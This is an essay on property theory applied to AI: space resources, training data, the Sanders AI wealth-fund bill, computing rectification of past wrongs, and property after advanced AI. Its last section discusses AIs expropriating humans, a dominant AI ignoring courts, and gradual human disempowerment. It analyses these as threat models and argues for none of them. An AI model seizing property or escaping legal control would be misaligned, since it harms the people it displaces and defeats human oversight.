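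In Hillel Steiner's version, shown in the table's middle row, everyone may take an equally valuable share of natural resources, and anyone who takes more owes the others for the excess. Michael Otsuka would adjust the shares so that everyone has an equally good opportunity for well-being. If Carl has a disability that makes life more expensive for him, he can claim more than 15. Vallentyne agrees with Otsuka, because people with equal shares of ice would still have very unequal talents and health. He also thinks the condition continues to apply after resources are claimed, so the present owners may have to pay out more if more people come to exist through no choice of theirs.

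These views explain well why arriving a week early shouldn't be worth 66 a year. But the fact that Ana didn't make the ice shows only that she can't claim it as its maker. Ben didn't make it either, so his equal claim needs a separate argument.

The economist Israel Kirzner rejected any such sharing because he thought that people who discover a resource in effect create it. Vallentyne thinks this argument fails. The argument is more plausible for a drug that nobody had imagined than for a crater that anyone could see through a telescope.

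### Does getting there first create a title?

Nozick discusses a case from the philosopher Hastings Rashdall, in which a traveller reaches the only water in a desert several miles ahead of the others and takes it all. The proviso forbids this, since the others would have reached the water themselves. By contrast, Nozick says that someone who finds a medicinal substance where nobody else would have looked may take it all, but that the claim weakens over time, as it becomes more likely that others would have found it.

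He suggests limiting patents for the same reason. They should last roughly as long as it would have taken someone else to make the invention independently, and anyone who independently invents it sooner should be free to use it. If n rivals search independently for a drug, and each would find it at an average rate of r times a year, the expected wait until one of them finds it is 1/(nr) years. That is 20 years for one rival with a rate of 0.05, but about two weeks for 50 automated laboratories with a rate of 0.5 each.

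On this view, a faster machine creates a valuable title only when its rivals would take much longer to make the same discovery, so exclusive rights to machine discoveries should get shorter as automated search spreads. A utilitarian might still want long patents, because no company would pay for drug trials in return for two weeks of exclusive sales. That is a reason to reward testing, but it doesn't show that the company is entitled to keep the idea from everyone who would soon have discovered it.

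Locke's account fits machines less well. He had little reason to worry about large claims because "No Mans Labour could subdue, or appropriate all". A fleet of robots has no such limit. His rule against spoilage doesn't help much either, since platinum keeps indefinitely. He also thought a hunter chasing a hare has already begun to own it. If Ben spends three years narrowing down a search and Ana's software reads his notes and finishes it overnight, Locke's remark about the hare favours Ben.

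Locke claims as his own the grass his horse has eaten and "the Turfs my Servant has cut". By analogy, whatever an AI system gathers belongs to the person it works for. The horse is the better comparison, because today's AI systems are property, while a servant agrees to work for someone. If Ben rents a model from Ana, their contract can settle which of them gets its discoveries, but it can't give either of them a better claim against a third party, Carl, than doing the work by hand would have.

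### Ice, metals and orbits

Current space law separates owning a place from owning what is extracted from it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that let companies own the resources they extract. Locke drew the same distinction for the sea, where fishermen own their catch but the ocean remains common. The distinction protects latecomers less when somebody can remove everything of value, because the right to visit a crater is worth little once someone else has taken all the ice.

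Governments still disagree about whether these national laws fit the treaty. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) discusses a proposed United Nations principle that extraction does not "inherently" amount to national appropriation. The working group had reached no common understanding on it. Under draft wording from COPUOS, the UN committee on outer space, the principles would not be legally binding. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026) records the group's plan to circulate a consolidated draft by early September and seek consensus by 2027. The stronger Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and requires states to share the benefits equitably, but no leading space power has joined it.

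Orbits differ from ice because satellites occupy them without using them up. Orbits can still become crowded, and IISL's *2026 Annual Space Law Symposium* (2026) reports projections that the number of satellites may grow substantially in the coming decades. States register planned satellites' frequencies and orbits with the International Telecommunication Union, and earlier filings generally get priority. Software could draft thousands of filings in a night, but filing quickly isn't enough, because operators lose their priority if they don't start using the frequencies within seven years. A follower of Steiner would go further and charge a yearly rent for each crowded orbit.

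### Training data

AI training data raises a different problem, because copying text or images leaves the originals in place. A company that trains a model on Shakespeare's plays leaves every play for everyone else, so it satisfies even Locke's strict condition. The model might later take work from playwrights, but Nozick's proviso doesn't cover harm from competition. The owner of a new sawmill, for example, owes rivals nothing when the price of timber falls.

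The proviso applies only to things that nobody owns, though, and much training data had owners. A company that copies a living novelist's book without permission can't justify this by showing that it left "enough, and as good" for others. It needed her consent, unless the law allows the use or copyright is not a just form of property. AI companies have argued in court that training is fair use, and some libertarians reject copyright altogether because copying deprives nobody of the original.

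Some material falls between these cases. Locke noted that English commons belonged to a parish by agreement, so nobody could fence off part of one without the other commoners' consent. Similarly, anyone may use open-source code, but often only on conditions its programmers have set. A company that ignores those conditions wrongs the programmers rather than the whole public.

### Half of the large AI companies

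In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* both that AI companies had "essentially" stolen the creative work of millions of people and that AI is built on a public resource more valuable than oil. The findings of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, include both claims.

The bill would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, data centres, computing hardware or advanced robotics. They would pay in new shares until the government held 50 per cent of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, halving each existing owner's stake. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors. Each year, Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. According to Leddy's *Sanders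 calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, estimates that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress.

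The idea was more popular with the public. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults and found that 69 per cent supported the stock transfer, including 59 per cent of Republicans. Support was 64 per cent among people whose question named Sanders. If each version went to half the sample, the margin of error for each figure is about 4 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The published results don't show whether supporters believed the companies had stolen something, AI was a public resource, or neither.

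If the companies stole creative work, they owe the people they stole it from. They would owe a novelist more than someone who had never published anything, and they would owe a French novelist as much as an American one with the same losses, as long as they had copied both. The money from the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement over pirated books was for the books' rights holders. An equal payment to every American doesn't match those debts. The tax doesn't match them either, because it would take half of a company that had licensed all its data, or of a robotics firm that had copied nothing.

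The public-resource premise better explains why everyone should get something. But Sanders describes the resource as the knowledge of mankind, and Americans are about 4 per cent of mankind. If the fund divided $350 billion a year among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year.

It is also hard to justify 50 per cent from this premise. Bloomberg Law's *Alaska is a model for taxing AI as an extracted natural resource* compares public data with Alaska's oil, whose revenue funds a yearly dividend for every resident. But companies bid for oil because only one of them can burn a given barrel, whereas they can all copy Shakespeare without outbidding each other. A left-libertarian who charged AI companies the competitive price of the common resources they used would therefore charge a lot for land, water and orbits but almost nothing for old texts. One of Bloomberg Law's examples,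 the works of Stephen King, isn't common property.

Someone could reach 50 per cent with the Shapley value, which divides gains by contribution rather than title. It gives each side half if the companies and the public's data are each worthless without the other. But if chipmakers count as a third essential party, each gets a third.

The libertarians' best answer to this premise is Nozick's example of the medical researcher, because a company that builds a model from freely available text leaves the same text for everyone else. The Hoover Institution similarly argues that AI isn't a natural resource and that its value depends on continued innovation by private firms. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, adds that Norway's and Alaska's funds drew on resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would confiscate half of private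 firms. This difference is real, but a consistent follower of Nozick would also ask how Alaska's government came to own the oil.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) replies that most Americans already benefit and points out that the average balance in one common type of retirement account rose by 11 per cent in a year. This doesn't show that the companies satisfy the proviso, which protects each person separately, including people with no retirement account.

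The AI companies have been more open to sharing than the libertarians. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports industry estimates that companies would donate stakes of 1 to 5 per cent. By donating a stake, a company would accept that sharing is good without accepting that it owes anyone a share.

The 50 per cent figure makes most sense as a means of control. Sanders wants the public to be able to block harmful decisions, and a holder of half the votes can defeat any proposal that needs a majority. This reason doesn't depend on where the training data came from, and it would apply equally to a dangerous company that had written all its own training data. DeHaven objects that a government which regulates companies it partly owns is like a referee with a financial stake in the teams. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders'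 AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) is sympathetic to Sanders's aims but also raises the concern that public ownership would entangle the public interest with corporate profit. The public wouldn't need half the shares to block harmful decisions if laws could block them.

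## What would an AI have to know to trace whether holdings are just?

To find out how Alaska's government came to own its oil, someone would have to examine the United States' 1867 purchase of the territory from Russia and ask what right Russia had to sell land where Alaska Natives already lived. If any step in such a chain was unjust, Nozick's principle of rectification applies. Nozick only sketched that principle, but clearly enough for a programmer to see what it would require.

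### Rectification as a calculation

The calculation has three inputs:

1. The past injustices.
2. The events that followed from them, up to the present.
3. The best estimate of what would have happened without them. If several things might have happened, the estimate weights each by its probability and takes the expected value.

The output is one or more descriptions of who should hold what. Unless present holdings already match one of these descriptions, someone must change them so that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing work by Ralf Bader, describes this change as a move from holdings that injustice partly produced to the holdings that would have arisen justly.

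Suppose Ana's grandmother stole a field from Ben's grandfather in 1960. Ana has it now, and it is worth $100,000. A program estimates what would have happened without the theft:

| What Ben's grandfather would have done | Probability | What Ben would have from it now |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the field | 50% | $100,000 |
| Sold it and saved the money | 30% | $60,000 |
| Sold it and spent the money | 20% | $0 |

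The expected value is $68,000. Ana could pay Ben that much and keep the field, or give him the field and receive $32,000 from him. Nozick suggests in a footnote that when the principle permits more than one result, the concern for equality he otherwise rejects might help people choose.

But Ana doesn't get $32,000 for nothing in any row of the table. If Ben's grandfather had sold the field, some buyer would have it. Ana keeps the $32,000 only because nobody knows who that buyer would have been. A full calculation would have to estimate everyone's holdings, not just the victim's.

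The second input is also a problem. Suppose Ben's grandfather opened a shop because he had lost his field, and Ben inherited $30,000 from it. Without the theft there would have been no shop, so Ben's expected loss falls to $38,000. If he had inherited $80,000 from the shop, the formula would give him nothing. That seems wrong, because the victim's hard work would excuse the thief's family from paying.

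It may also be uncertain whether the theft happened. Suppose the program has 100 cases like this one and estimates an 80 per cent chance of theft in each, so about 80 of the claims are genuine. If it multiplies each $68,000 claim by 0.8, all 100 holders pay $54,400. The 80 real victims each get $13,600 too little and the 20 innocent holders each pay $54,400 too much, for a total error of about $2.2 million. If it treats every claim as proved, as a civil court would on the balance of probabilities, the total error falls to about $1.4 million, but the 20 innocent holders bear all of it.

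Nozick might object to both methods. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks it is wrong to extract restitution from someone without a well-justified belief that they violated your rights, even if they did. On this view, it is wrong for a program to take the right amount from the right person by a lucky guess. Someone would have to decide whether 80 per cent is enough for a well-justified belief.

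### How doubt builds up along a chain

Most holdings have changed owners many times. Suppose a piece of land has been transferred 50 times, and each transfer had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw, such as a forged deed or a threat. The chance that none of the transfers was seriously flawed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. After 35 transfers, at least one serious flaw is more likely than not.

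Better searching helps a great deal. The last column shows the chance of a clean chain after a search that would have caught nine in ten flaws and found none:

| Transfers | Before the search | After a search that finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 36.4% | 90.3% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 81.6% |

Flaws in a chain of sales are seldom independent. If one registrar handled 20 of the sales, they may all be good or, if the registrar was corrupt, all be bad. That makes a wholly clean chain more likely than in the table, but one discovery of corruption could undermine every title in the registrar's district. Some flaws also leave no evidence. If a neighbour threatened a farmer into selling in 1890, there is probably no record of the threat.

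Purchases also make the chain branch. If Ana bought the land with stolen money, she owes somebody, so the program has to trace the money as well as the land. The previous owners of each may have bought or earned it in exchange for something else. If every step back leads to another exchange, the number of histories to check doubles each time, from 2 after one step to 1,024 after ten.

Even a 64 per cent chance of a flaw in Ana's title doesn't show that she should give up the land. The program would also need to find someone with a better claim, and doubts about her title are not evidence that Ben has one.

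### Half a million pirated books

The settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic* involved an unusually large attempt to trace the victims of a recent wrong. Authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for downloading their books from two pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the deal on July 20, 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists 482,460 works. To find their owners, administrators searched the web and combined records from more than 170 publishers, authors' organizations, the Copyright Office, book-number databases and Amazon. They reached potential owners of 99.5 per cent of the works, and by mid-April people had claimed 91.3 per cent.

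Eligibility for the settlement depended partly on good records. It covered only books that had a standard book number or Amazon's equivalent and whose owners had registered the copyright within certain time limits. The owner of an unregistered book can still sue Anthropic but gets nothing from this fund, even though the company may have copied that book in the same way.

The payments don't follow Nozick's formula. Dividing the fund by the number of works gives about $3,100 for each, before lawyers' fees and costs, whether a book sold a million copies or a hundred. At one point, people had claimed only about 54 per cent of the works. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* calculates that if claims had stopped there, each claimed work would have received around $4,876, even though nobody's loss would have been any larger.

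Measuring the loss requires knowing what Anthropic would have done instead of pirating the books. If it would have bought one $20 copy of each, the piracy cost a book's owners at most $20. If it would have had to negotiate a licence, they might have lost thousands. American copyright law lets owners avoid this question by claiming damages within a fixed range, usually starting at $750 per work. The court could therefore compare the payment with that minimum rather than with actual losses.

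In the Anthropic copyright settlement, authors and publishers who disagree about how to share a payment can take the dispute to a court-appointed Special Master. According to the settlement's official website, the first instalments were expected to go out in the week of November 23, 2026, with payment held back for any work still in dispute. The wrongdoer was known, the files were listed and most of the owners were still alive, yet the process took lawyers and administrators more than a year after the parties had agreed on terms.

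### Reading old appraisal cards

AI has helped more with an older wrong, racial discrimination in US mortgage insurance. The US government began insuring mortgages in the 1930s, and it instructed appraisers in its manual to give a neighbourhood's racial composition more weight than the features of the house. By the 1940s, appraisers valued similar homes very differently in white neighbourhoods and in communities of colour. Officials also denied mortgage insurance in many places where Black people and immigrants lived, a practice known as redlining.

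Researchers who want to estimate what this cost each family need to know what the houses were worth beforehand, but many counties keep those figures on handwritten cards. Bhaskar, Hajra and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, built a system to read the 1933 values for Hamilton County, Ohio, which includes Cincinnati. One program finds the right box on a scanned card, and an AI model trained on handwritten digits reads the number in it. The first program extracted a box from 89 per cent of 56,037 cards. In tests, about 85 per cent of the model's readings were within 5 per cent of the true value. That rose to nearly 95 per cent when the researchers kept only the 90 per cent of readings the model was most confident about. The model's mistakes were rare but large, because dropping one digit turns $3,200 into $320.

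For houses without scanned cards, another model predicted the 1933 value from features such as floor area and the number of rooms. Its predictions were off by about 17 per cent on average in Hamilton County and 23 per cent in a second Ohio county. The model relied on present-day descriptions of the houses, so it could count a later extension as part of the original building.

Better models will probably make fewer of these errors, and they could read every old card in the country at little expense. That would greatly improve the record of what happened, but it would not show what a particular house would be worth today if appraisers had ignored race, or whether the family would still own it.

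### Questions that no record answers

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that anyone can complete the calculation. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2019* (2019) illustrates his point with the estate a slave would have left if the slaveholder had paid wages. Some people would have invested the money well and others would have lost it, so the estate's present value might be large or negligible.

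Nozick holds that only actual transfers create titles. His theory therefore fits awkwardly with a program that decides who owns a field today by assuming that everyone would have made sensible choices, because the program would be relying on sales that never took place.

Another approach is to treat the theft as a debt that heirs inherit, with interest. This relies on real wills instead of imagined choices, but someone must pick the interest rate. A debt of $1,000 grows to about $7,200 in a century at 2 per cent and to about $131,500 at 5 per cent. Archives can show what banks paid each year, but not whether the victim would have saved at a bank, bought land or spent the money on school fees.

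The program also needs to know which wrongs to undo. Suppose Ben's grandfather had himself stolen the field from Carl's grandfather. Undoing only the later theft gives the field to Ben, while undoing both gives it to Carl. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2021* (2021) asks why anyone should imagine undoing just one historical injustice rather than all of them. Undoing them all would be more consistent, but a world without any past conquest, slavery or theft would be so different from ours that any estimate of Ben's share in it would mean little.

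Ben might not exist in that world, because if his grandfather had kept the field, he might never have moved to town and met Ben's grandmother. The calculation would then have no figure for what Ben would have had. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. The debt approach largely avoids it because Ben doesn't have to show that the theft made him worse off. Ana's family owed Ben's grandfather, who left the claim to his children, and they left it to Ben.

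### Can circumstances cancel an old wrong?

Waldron also argues that a change in circumstances can *supersede* an injustice, meaning that what was unjust no longer is. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron, 2004), he imagines several groups living on a plain, each with its own waterhole. Group F forces its way into group G's waterhole out of greed, which is unjust. Later, F's own waterhole and others nearby dry up. G would now have to share its water with F even if F had never invaded, so Waldron concludes that F's use of the water is no longer unjust.

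He thinks people can deny this only if they hold that property rights never depend on circumstances. Nozick can't hold that, because his proviso limits what the owner of a desert's last waterhole may charge. But a follower of Nozick could say that the waterhole still belongs to G, so F has to leave when the rain comes back.

Waldron applies the thesis to New Zealand. The British Crown bought 34 million acres of the South Island from the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu for just over £14,750, about a tenth of a penny an acre, and left the tribe 35,000 acres. A tribunal found that the Crown had acted unconscionably. Since then, the country's population has grown about twentyfold, and new technology has transformed its farms and cities. Waldron finds it implausible that justice now requires anything close to what it required in 1840. He accepts that descendants can properly demand apologies and may have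 a claim to at least symbolic compensation, but he rejects returning the land to its former owners as though nothing had changed.

One reply is that the wrongs haven't ended. The abstract of Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession", posted on Turtle Talk in 2011, argues that Waldron overlooks injustices that people still commit against Indigenous people. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, distinguishes giving back the thing itself from making amends for the wrong. If G's water is now keeping F's children alive, G can't demand exclusive use of it, but F may still owe G something for the invasion. Harrison adds that only the wrongdoer can make these amends, so F would still owe them even if a third group made up G's losses. An AI could therefore compensate victims fully from public funds without settling what the wrongdoers owed.

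Waldron treats compensation for the original wrong as a separate question, so he and Harrison may disagree mainly about how much is due. Waldron's thesis is most convincing when innocent people would die if something were returned, and less convincing when a prosperous country could return some land, or pay for it, without leaving anyone in need.

A program applying the thesis would need to know what happened in the 1840s, how scarce resources are now, and who needs them. It would also need a moral judgment. Christie's *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals* quotes Waldron as saying that everything depends on which circumstances count as morally significant. A census can show that the population grew twentyfold, but not whether that growth weakens a tribe's claim.

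### Nozick's rough rule

Nozick had a fallback for societies that lack good historical information. He suggests that a rough rule for rectifying injustice might be to organize society so that its worst-off group does as well as possible. This assumes that victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they otherwise would have been, and that the poorest people are the most likely to be victims or their descendants. The rule is very close to Rawls's difference principle, which Nozick spends much of the same chapter attacking.

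He says that this rule may well be implausible, and that each society should look for the workable rule that best fits its own history. Until someone works out what rectification requires in a particular society, he says, nobody can use his theory to condemn any scheme of transfer payments there, unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify it. He thinks socialism would be too harsh a punishment "for our sins", but that past wrongs might require a more extensive state in the short run.

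The rule's accuracy depends on how closely poverty tracks past wrongs. Suppose 30 of a town's 100 poor families have unpaid claims, and so do 10 of its 100 rich families. Paying every poor family reaches 30 of the 40 rightful claimants, but 70 of the 100 payments go to families with no claim. An AI could estimate how often the rule would pay the right families by investigating a random sample from each group, without tracing everyone's property. The estimate would still depend on which interest rate someone chose and which wrongs they decided to count.

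Lohia and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Fairness*, use a group-based method. They cite 2019 median wealth figures of $184,000 for white Americans and $23,000 for Black Americans, and argue that housing discrimination did much to create the gap. They then use machine learning to estimate how much money rejected Black applicants would need to qualify for a prime mortgage. This is a useful estimate of the cost of one remedy, but it doesn't measure what each family lost to redlining. For example, it leaves out someone whose grandparents lost a home but who never applied for a loan.

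*Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) argues from American court cases that a correction should match the size of the past discrimination. It concedes that current methods for making algorithms fair don't distinguish between the sources of a racial gap or identify who was responsible for it. Both matter under the entitlement theory because they determine who owes whom.

### What end-state rules need instead

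A program that follows an end-state rule can ignore all of this, but it has demanding information needs of its own:

| | Entitlement theory | End-state rule |
|---|---|---|
| About the past | Every acquisition, transfer and wrong | Nothing |
| About the present | Who holds each thing | How much each person has, and usually how well off they are |
| About what might be | What would have happened without each wrong | What each available policy would do |

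A government can test a prediction about a tax by introducing the tax and observing the results, but nobody can rerun the years since 1960 without the theft of a field to see what would have happened. Information about the present can also be hard to get, since people hide money abroad and well-being is no easier to measure than the effort that some desert theorists want to reward.

Mistakes also last longer under the entitlement theory. Under an end-state principle, a program that records Ana's income as $30,000 when it is $50,000 can correct the error with next year's figures. But under the entitlement theory, a forged deed from 1950 that the program misses makes every later title to that land defective. A title register started today would prevent new gaps in the records but couldn't repair old ones. Land with a 36 per cent chance of a just history would remain just as uncertain, however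 carefully the program recorded later sales.

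## Should existing property be carried through a transition to advanced AI?

Suppose Ana owns shares worth $10,000 and Ben owns shares worth $10 billion. Both holdings may stem from old wrongs that nobody can trace, but the law treats both people as owners. Then AI systems learn to do almost all work better and more cheaply than people, and everyone's wealth grows a thousandfold. Ana now has $10 million and Ben has $10 trillion. He is still a million times richer, and she can't catch up by working because hardly anyone pays for human work any more.

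The example assumes that both of them would keep their shares. That depends on whether AIs, or the people who control them, would respect a share register, which is a question about power and incentives. Whether they should is a separate question about justice, since unjust titles might survive and a powerful AI might ignore just ones.

### Would AIs respect human property?

If people can't earn wages, they will have to live on what they own or on what governments give them from taxes. Shares and taxes are both worthless unless the AIs that run the economy obey the law, so some writers want to give AIs a reason to obey it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages and own things, so that they would have something to lose if property became insecure.

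Assadi asks why the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would fear being next, and people who expect to lose what they have stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921, Russian industrial output fell by 80 per cent, according to his interview in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Expropriation surely explains some of that fall, but it can't explain all of it because a civil war was also under way.

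Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, objects that Alaskans do useful work. If people produced nothing, AIs could take their property under the rule "take only from the useless", and no productive AI would need to worry. Assadi replies that every AI can expect better models to make it obsolete one day, and that by then it will have savings and won't want to have helped establish a rule that lets others take them.

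This clever reply depends on AI progress continuing. Suppose there will be three generations of AI, and everyone knows that the third is the last. The third can rob everyone else because it has no successors to fear. The second can predict this and knows that its own restraint won't protect it, so it may as well rob the first generation and the humans now. The first can reason the same way about robbing the humans. Assadi's argument is therefore strongest if no AI can be confident that it is the last.

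Assadi also accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows everyone else, since it would have nobody to reassure. In a post last edited in January 2026, he put the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without extra chips, at 5 to 10 per cent. His worst historical case is Tasmania, where British settlers in the 19th century took everything from a long-isolated people with very simple technology. He thinks AIs are more likely to behave like those settlers if a powerful AI society appears suddenly than if AIs gradually join human firms and come to rely on human law.

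Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also favour property rights for AIs, along with rights to make contracts and to sue for harm. They model people and AIs as players in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Here is a version with invented payoffs, with the people's payoff first:

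| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Trade can change the game if people and AIs can make enforceable contracts. Suppose trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from peace. Peace is then worth 5 to each side and a surprise attack only 4, so neither side wants to attack if it expects the other to keep the peace. But if each side expects the other to attack, both will still attack even with contracts, because attacking then yields 1 and waiting yields 0.

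Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs only protections, such as a right not to be shut down, would help much less. People lose about as much from such a right as AIs gain, whereas both sides gain from a trade.

Trade can keep the peace only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs' time may become so valuable that they hire people for less valuable tasks, even tasks that AIs do better. But if another copy of an AI could do a clerk's work for 10 cents an hour, nobody would pay a human clerk much more than that, which isn't enough to live on. Assadi's argument avoids this problem because people could live entirely on what they own.

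### A smaller share of a larger economy

In a forum discussion of Salib and Goldstein's paper *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asks whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that something like this could happen without any theft.

Its main comparison is with the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, peacefully in many countries. Growth came from factories and railways, mostly in new firms that landowners didn't own. Modern investors can buy index funds, but these leave out most start-ups. Investors also can't tell exactly how much a new venture will earn, so they leave some of the gains to whoever runs it.

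Small losses in each round of growth can greatly reduce existing owners' share of the economy over time. If they capture 99 per cent of the value in each round, their share after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below a half after 69 rounds. If they capture only half, their share is below 1 per cent after seven. They may still get richer. If the economy doubles in each round while their share falls by 1 per cent, their wealth nearly doubles.

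But the aristocrats lost ground to other people. AIs can't legally own anything today, so gains that escape existing owners go to other humans. If AIs had property rights, they could keep those gains and reinvest them. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi expects that AIs would then end up with all the capital, even if they always respected human property. So Assadi's proposal might protect every human title and still leave humanity with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth. Ana might not mind, since she would still have her $10 million, but this should bother anyone who hopes ownership will keep people in charge.

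*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* adds that owners often have little control over what they own. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and they would understand even less if those managers were AIs that thought faster than humans. The essay therefore recommends preventing AIs from supporting themselves and pursuing long-term goals independently of people, which is almost the opposite of giving them wages and bank accounts.

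### The goals an AI receives

All these arguments assume many AIs that need to deal with one another. A single AI with enough power to ignore courts would allocate resources according to its goals, which need not take anyone's current wealth into account. If its developers told it to maximise total welfare, it would leave Ben his $10 trillion only if that was the best use of the money. If they told it to serve paying customers, his fortune would matter a great deal. It could also end up with goals that nobody intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, compares relying on legal titles in such a world to writing a claim of ownership in crayon and waving it at the sea.

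Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers whether a benevolent AI might equalize wealth without being told to. It is pessimistic about this because AI companies have an interest in building systems that obey the company, and governments have an interest in systems that obey the government. If that is right, what happens to Ana's shares may depend on a line in a design document about whom the AI should obey when instructions conflict. The essay suggests that the US government could ask now to be named in that line.

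### What speaks for keeping present titles

For a follower of Nozick, inventing a machine doesn't transfer property. If Ana was justly entitled to her shares before a breakthrough in AI, she still is afterward. But she is entitled only to the shares, not to their value or to a fixed fraction of the world's wealth, so she has no grounds for complaint if new firms drive hers out of business.

Today's owners also have no special claim to things that nobody owns yet, such as distant stars. Suppose a developer told an AI to divide the stars in proportion to people's bank balances on the day of the transition. This would apply a patterned principle, "to each according to past wealth," which Nozick's theory doesn't support, even though it may look like respect for existing property.

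Ana has a different claim based on legitimate expectations. She went without holidays to save $10,000 for her old age, under laws that entitled her to keep it. Cancelling her savings would be unfair, but this reason supports only a limited claim. She expected modest comfort, not $10 million, and Ben could hardly have planned his life around $10 trillion. Both also knew that governments change taxes.

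Another reason to keep existing titles is that whoever ran a large redistribution might give themselves nearly everything. During a transition, that would probably be whoever controlled the most capable AI. Outsiders could easily check whether they were obeying a rule that left every recorded title alone, whereas a promise to divide the world fairly would leave a lot of room for excuses. This seems the best of the three reasons, because it holds even if many titles are unjust. But it supports keeping titles only until some accountable body can decide what to do next. The rule also restrains people much less if they already own the leading AI companies, since they could obey it and still become far richer than everyone else.

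### Inequality without a way up

The case against starts with the unjust history of many present holdings, which nobody is likely to untangle before a transition. In the past, people who started with nothing could at least gain ground on an heir to stolen wealth. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that they will lose that chance once AI replaces human labour.

Money is surprisingly hard to turn into results today because it can't reliably buy talent. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded his rocket company Blue Origin, yet SpaceX started later with less money and became far more successful. But anyone who can pay for the computing power can copy a talented AI. Rich people would then no longer need to find gifted employees or fear gifted rivals, and people with talent but no money would have no way to rise.

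Trammell and Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that when the rich accumulate capital, each unit earns less and workers' wages rise, because a third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands. This has helped to keep inequality in check, but the effect disappears if robots can use the hammers.

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 1 would mean that one person had everything. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They think the income Gini might settle at around 0.95 after full automation if everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same returns, paid the same tax rate and had no shocks to their wealth.

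They expect it to keep rising, because rich people tend to save more and have access to better investments. So a thousandfold gain for everyone is an optimistic assumption. If Ben earned 10 per cent a year, his fortune would grow a thousandfold in about 72 years. At 8 per cent, Ana's $10,000 would grow to only about $2.6 million in that time, leaving him nearly 4 million times richer than her. She would do even worse if her savings were in an ordinary house, as much of poorer Americans' wealth is, because houses contribute little to an automated economy.

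Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to doubt that the ratios would stay fixed. Voters might be more willing to tax immortal, idle billionaires than entrepreneurs. Heirs might divide fortunes among very many children. And if returns reached a thousandfold a year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later. The widest gap might then be between people who were alive early enough to invest and people born centuries later.

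These possibilities make a frozen ranking less certain, but the last offers little reassurance to people born later. Many defences of inequality appeal to effort, choice or the chance to rise, and none of these would apply to a baby whose prospects depended entirely on an inheritance. Nozick's theory is less affected because it never relied on them. But under its Lockean proviso, owners would owe compensation, though perhaps not much, to anyone left worse off than if nobody had ever owned anything. That might include someone who could neither earn a wage nor find unowned land.

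### Property as a product of law

Murphy and Nagel deny that anyone has a prior right to pre-tax income, and they would also question whether existing property is a fixed thing that can be carried over. In their view, company law, contract law and tax law together determine what Ben's shares entitle him to. If the law had always taxed fortunes above $1 billion heavily, he would own less, but nobody could say the tax had taken what was already his.

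On this view, a government that keeps its old tax code after a transition is making a choice as much as one that replaces it. The old code suited an economy in which owners needed workers and investment raised wages. If neither is still true, citizens can reasonably ask for different rules.

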